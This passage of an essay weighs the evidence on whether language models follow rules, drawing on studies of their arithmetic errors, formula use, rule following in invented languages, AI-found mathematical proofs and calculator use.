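The experimenter should instead use sums like 246 + 155, where the tens digits add up to 9 and the hundreds digits don't. Now *C* still predicts 90%, but *G* predicts 50%. Suppose the network gets nine out of ten right. If *D* stands for this result, Bayes' rule gives

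$$\frac{P(C \mid D)}{P(G \mid D)} = \frac{P(C)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(D \mid C)}{P(D \mid G)}$$

The left side is the odds after the test. On the right, the odds before the test are multiplied by how much better *C* predicted the result. If the experimenter began by giving *C* a probability of 20% and *G* 80%, the calculation is

$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times \frac{0.9^9 \times 0.1}{0.5^{10}} \approx \frac{1}{4} \times 40 = 10$$

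Odds of 10 to 1 give *C* a probability of about 91%. If the network had got only six right, that probability would have fallen to about 1%. Ten well-chosen sums can therefore provide stronger evidence for or against *C* than a thousand random ones.

The 91% depends on the assumption that *C* and *G* are the only possibilities. A network that looked two columns back and made the same slips as *C* would also get 90% of these sums right, so the test is not evidence against it. To distinguish it from *C*, the experimenter needs a sum with a longer carry chain, such as 647 + 358. A test can only distinguish between hypotheses that someone has already thought of and that predict different results.

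No test on numbers below 1,000 can distinguish *C* from the hypothesis that the network uses column addition up to 100 digits and answers 5 after that. Someone who thought the second hypothesis a million times less likely than *C* before the test should still think so afterwards. A 101-digit sum would distinguish the two, but it wouldn't distinguish *C* from a version with a threshold of 102 digits. Hardly anyone would bother giving a person such a test. But a network trained only on sums of up to 100 digits would quite likely fail at 101, so the experimenter should test that length first.

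## From results on sums to claims about language models

People cite arithmetic experiments to support claims about language models in general. Two inferences are especially common. Some people conclude from a model's failure at long sums that it follows no rules, while others conclude from a model's ability to prove theorems that it must follow rules. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) presents evidence for both. Researchers at Apple reported a "complete accuracy collapse" in models that write out steps, and soon afterwards such models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

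### From long sums to no rules

The inference from failure is quite plausible. Addition is one of the simplest rules, and a language model's training text explains it many times. The rule stays the same as the numbers get longer. If a model still can't add 50-digit numbers, it seems not to have learned the rule, and it is hard to see how it could have learned more complicated ones, such as the rules of logic.

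The argument holds only if the wrong answers aren't just slips in applying the rule, and if addition is representative of the rules a model might learn.

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on slips. They asked leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, to add numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write just the answer. This prompt doesn't stop a reasoning model from working out steps beforehand. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, but most of the errors were of two kinds. Sometimes a model added as if one number's digits were in the wrong columns. At other times it got a carry wrong where a column's total, including any carry coming in, was 9 or 10. Together, these mistakes accounted for 63% of GPT-5's errors, 88% of Claude's and 92% of Gemini's.

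The carry errors seemed to occur independently, as slips do. In random sums, about one column in five has a total of 9 or 10, so a 50-digit sum has about ten such columns. A model that got 2% of them wrong would get about 82% of 50-digit sums right and 67% of 100-digit ones.

They aren't quite the slips a person would make, though. Someone who forgets to carry is as likely to do so after 8 + 9 as after 5 + 5. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, describe an explanation by Wen and colleagues that fits the models better. For any column, let $r_1$ be the sum of the two digits in the next column to the right, $r_2$ the sum in the column after that, and so on. Then the *carry potential* is

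$$\Phi = \frac{r_1}{10} + \frac{r_2}{100} + \frac{r_3}{1000} + \dots$$

Rounding this quantity down gives the carry. For the hundreds column of 246 + 155, it is 0.9 + 0.11 = 1.01, so there is a carry. For 256 + 142, it is 0.9 + 0.08 = 0.98, so there is none. A network that tracked this quantity with an error of a few hundredths would often confuse the two cases, and Mistral and Gemma got the first digit wrong most often on sums like these.

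Such a network seems to follow a rule, since without noise it would get every carry right. But this isn't the rule taught in school, where a person doing column addition only has to remember a 1. When a carry passes through ten columns, the network's carry potential differs from 1 by about one part in ten billion, so a network with any fixed amount of noise will fail on long enough carry chains.

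Sideways shifts, which made up most of GPT-5's errors, have a different cause. GPT-5 reads numbers in groups of three digits from the left, so a number whose length isn't a multiple of three ends with a shorter group. It was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. These errors are a good reason to doubt that GPT-5 can find the right columns in a long number, but they say little about whether it can follow rules for anything other than numbers.

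### Writing a formula and using it

The 214 pairs of word problems from Barman and colleagues are a broader test than addition, because a model has to write a formula for one problem and use it to solve another. In one pair, Janet's hens lay 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Given a letter for each quantity, the model had to write the formula for her income, $(a-b-c)d$. It then had to apply the formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, reserves 89 for testing, uses 53 for calibration and sells the rest for $17 each. The answer is 205 × 17 = 3,485.

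Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B were almost equally good at solving the new problems directly, but they scored 86.9% and 72.0% when they used their own formulas. The smaller model's ability to solve a problem was therefore a poor guide to its ability to state and use a general solution. The larger model's gap is weaker evidence of this. It wrote a correct formula for 89% of the problems, so even applying those formulas perfectly would have left it slightly below its direct score of 91.6%. Its 86.9% represents 186 correct answers, 181 of which came from correct formulas. In the other five cases, either a wrong formula happened to give the right number or the model didn't rely on its formula.

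When the largest number in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B's score with its own formulas fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, although it still wrote more than 85% of the formulas correctly. Barman and colleagues rightly conclude that producing a formula is different from being able to apply it reliably. But Qwen3-32B got only 36.4% of these problems right when it solved them directly, and 45.3% when the researchers also listed the value of each letter. Using its own formula therefore lowered its score very little. It lost most of its points on calculations with 13-digit numbers, a weakness already seen in the addition experiments.

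Barman and colleagues also gave the models a rule for column addition and had them write down every step. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit ones. It followed the rule throughout in only 24 of the 90 five-digit sums it got right.

Across all lengths, the model correctly removed each pair of digits after adding them in more than 99.9% of steps. But it wrote the correct carry only 49.4% of the time, no better than if it had always written the same digit. Its written steps, like Claude's account of carrying the 1, were a poor record of how it got its answers.

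The rule still helped Qwen3-32B on 35-digit sums, even though the model mostly failed to follow it. The model scored 39% with the rule, 26% when the prompt asked only for the answer, and 14% when the prompt asked for a step-by-step calculation without saying how to do it. Perhaps writing the two numbers out repeatedly, one digit shorter each time, made it easier to find the columns. The other models usually did worse with the rule than without it.

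These were open models, well behind the leading ones, and the researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode. The results are therefore weak evidence about how often the best current models fail to carry out a rule they can state.

### Rules for invented languages

Anyone who claims that language models follow no rules also has to explain how they handle rules unrelated to numbers. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, Qwen, OLMo and Llama without giving any examples of correct output. A "stochastic parrot" is a model that only strings words together according to superficial statistics. The researchers designed the languages so that such statistics would usually lead to the wrong answer.

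One task used letter pairs that are rare in English. When the prompt asked for an ordinary story, GPT-4o used practically none of them. When the prompt listed the pairs but still asked for ordinary English, they made up about 0.2% of the letter pairs in a typical story. When the prompt presented them as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the figure was 57%. The last two prompts contained the same list, so its presence alone can't explain the difference.

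In a harder task, the models had to translate between two invented languages. In one, the endings -qw, -jx and -kz marked the past, present and future. In the other, -jx marked the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All the models' answers were closer to the right translation than random strings were. This is weak evidence, because an answer could beat a random string just by containing some of the right pieces. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen sometimes produced exact translations, which are much better evidence.

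Performance dropped sharply when the translation had to consist mainly of numerals and punctuation and share no characters with the prompt. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 by how many short strings of characters it shared with the correct one. Qwen had a median score of 0.65 with its reasoning mode on, while GPT-4o scored 0.06 and OLMo and Llama scored 0. Models had similar trouble when Yan and colleagues replaced the digits in sums with arbitrary symbols. In both cases, familiar symbols seem to help a model follow a rule even when the rule doesn't depend on them.

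Zimmerman and colleagues claim only to have shown that some models follow rules under some conditions. A single such case is enough to refute the claim that language models never follow rules, but it doesn't show that any of these models follows rules reliably.

### From theorems to rules

In 2026, language models began to solve famous problems in mathematics. They disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for almost 90 years. In August, OpenAI announced that it had solved ten more major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. One concerns how many points are needed to guarantee a single-coloured triangle when each line between two points is given one of $k$ colours. OpenAI proved that this number grows faster than exponentially as $k$ increases. The mathematician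 Timothy Gowers wrote a few days later that he had not necessarily expected to see a solution to this problem in his lifetime (Gowers (2026), *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*).

These results appear to be strong evidence that the models apply the rules of inference reliably. A proof is valid only if every step follows from what came before, so a model is unlikely to get through a long one by luck. The models also can't have memorized these results, because nobody had found them before.

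What the argument leaves out is that a valid proof doesn't have to come from a reliable process. Suppose a model gets each step of a 200-step argument right 99% of the time. It will then complete the whole argument correctly in

$$0.99^{200} \approx 13\%$$

of its attempts. If it makes ten attempts and someone or something catches the faulty ones, the chance of at least one correct proof is about 76%. Now suppose that the same model adds two 200-digit numbers, gets each column right 99% of the time and has only one attempt. It will score 13%. The model is equally reliable at each step in both cases, but one result would make headlines as a mathematical discovery and the other as a failure to do primary-school arithmetic. Success at theorems and failure at long sums are therefore compatible, and neither result alone tells us how reliable the individual steps are.

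A model needs even less reliability to find a counterexample. The Jacobian conjecture says, roughly, that if a system of polynomials passes a certain test, another system of polynomials can undo it. The model found a system that passes the test but can't be undone by any other polynomials. The formula fits in a tweet, and checking it takes only algebra. Only the check has to follow the rules of algebra exactly, however the model arrived at the formula.

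Gowers observes that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved by early August were of this kind. But he doubts that "good at finding counterexamples" adequately describes what models can do. Models had also proved difficult statements, and the distinction is less clear than it sounds. For example, Vinogradov's theorem says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. One could describe it as the discovery of a number $N$ beyond which there are no exceptions, but nobody would call that a counterexample. By the autumn, Bolton and colleagues could also cite an AI proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids.

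Gowers finds the results extraordinarily impressive, but in August he didn't think models were better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics. Models work so much faster than people that, if they were better at all of it, they would have produced many more results. He expected his remarks to go out of date quickly.

In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, Andrew Lampinen quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who thought the Jacobian counterexample looked "like a massive miracle" and was very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Something must have guided the model towards it, and Lampinen thinks this was a sense of which approaches looked promising, built up from experience, much like a mathematician's intuition. On this view, the results support the idea that networks can learn to do mathematics without built-in symbols.

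Others see them as successes for neurosymbolic AI, since the models may have written programs or used software to check their work. Marcus also credits the conventional software around the models, while Lampinen regards such tools as the model's pencil and paper.

The published results can't settle this disagreement because, as Lampinen acknowledges, the full details of how the models found them aren't public. A better test would give the same model the same problems with and without its tools, and with and without room to write. If the model still found promising ideas without the tools but made more mistakes in working them out, that would support Lampinen's view. If it no longer found any, the tools must have contributed more than he allows.

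The theorems are strong evidence against the idea that a model can only repeat or slightly adapt answers in its training text. They don't show that the network applies rules in a single pass, which is what most of the arithmetic experiments tested. A model that writes pages of mathematics can look back at each line, correct it and start again, but a model can't do this when it has to give the first digit of a sum immediately.

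### Small networks and large ones

These comparisons mix models that differ in kind, size, training and way of answering, so a result from one setting may not hold in another. Researchers understand small networks best, but most people want to know about large ones.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* compares small transformers, each trained from scratch on a single task, with five large pretrained models on the same tasks. The large models got a description of the task and three solved examples, and had to answer with their reasoning turned off. The small transformers learned to tell whether a list of 0s and 1s contained more of one than the other. After training on lists of up to 32 items, they could handle lists of 256. None of the large models could do this reliably with 128 items. But at least one large model could tell whether two points in a graph were directly connected,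 which the small transformers did not learn to do well enough on larger graphs.

Results can therefore fail to transfer in either direction. Neither group could reliably add long binary numbers, but even this shared failure doesn't show that transformers can't add. Cho and colleagues' small networks added very long decimal numbers when their position codes marked the columns.

A theory can correctly predict a failure for the wrong reason. Several theories imply that a transformer can't determine whether a long list contains an odd or even number of 1s. The small transformers did fail at this, but they also couldn't learn the answers to their training examples. That suggests they failed because training couldn't find a solution, rather than because none existed. A larger model might therefore succeed, even though the theories correctly predicted that the small ones would fail.

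Positive results are easier to use than negative ones. If one small transformer learns a rule without built-in symbols, that disproves the claim that transformers in general can't. But it doesn't show whether Claude or GPT has learned the same rule, so researchers still have to look for it in those models, as they did with the circular codes for numbers.

### Multiplication with and without written steps

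A model multiplies far more accurately when it can write out its steps. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, tested GPT-5 on numbers with up to 15 significant digits. It got 97.8% of multiplications right with its reasoning set to the maximum, but only 14.2% with its reasoning set to the minimum. The weights aren't public, so the researchers couldn't rule out that GPT-5 used a calculator, although they told it not to.

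*LLM Mental Math*, an informal test by the GitHub user sanand0 (2025, updated June 2026), gives more recent figures. Each model attempts seven multiplications, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 attempts right.

| Model | How it answered | Numbers multiplied | Correct (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | At once | Up to 3 × 4 digits | 25–61 | Bolton and colleagues |
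| GPT-5 | Minimal reasoning | Up to 15 significant digits | 14.2 | Kreitner and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | Maximal reasoning | Up to 15 significant digits | 97.8 | Kreitner and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3 | Not controlled | Up to 9 × 9 digits | 100 | sanand0 |

The perfect scores are less informative than they look. The test had only seven problems, and their digits mostly run in sequence, so some of the answers may be online. The test also didn't control whether a model wrote out steps. In May 2025, no model passed the hardest problem, but the answer key at the time contained a rounding error, so the test may have marked correct answers as wrong. GPT-5 has had several successors, but the comparison between its two settings is much more useful because the same model did the same kind of problem both times.

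In Kreitner and colleagues' tests, models did very well on addition with or without extensive reasoning. How well a model adds in a single pass is therefore a poor predictor of how well it multiplies in a single pass, since the middle digits of a product are much harder to work out. With written steps, the models could multiply, but they needed between 5,000 and 30,000 tokens for one calculation that a person could do on a sheet of paper.

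The single-pass errors are also a reason not to treat written and unwritten multiplication as the same skill. According to *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026), the wrong answers of larger Qwen2.5 models were more often off by a multiple of ten, up to 100, than those of smaller ones. A person who slips in long multiplication might make the same kind of error. The paper takes this as a sign that larger models rely less on memory and more on an algorithm. But an answer that is off by a multiple of ten still has the right last digit, and getting that digit right takes only a memorized table of single-digit products.

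Bolton and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's errors that long multiplication doesn't explain. When the model got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. A person who forgot to carry a 1 would get the parity wrong every time. The pattern makes more sense if the model uses something like the clocks that researchers have found for addition, and if the two-hour clock, which tracks parity, is more reliable than the rest. Llama and Gemma models of similar size didn't show the pattern, so it may be peculiar to Qwen.

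### With a calculator

The question changes again when a model can use tools. Bie and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with the ability to run code. It usually added the numbers with a short program and did far better than any model without tools, but it still occasionally made mistakes, either because it didn't run a program or because it copied the result incorrectly.

Someone who wants to know whether to trust a chatbot with an invoice should test it with its tools, since that is how it will do the work. A near-perfect score would be good evidence that the whole system is reliable, but not that the network itself can add. The remaining mistakes show that the network sometimes fails to use a calculator or to copy a long number correctly, not that it can't add.
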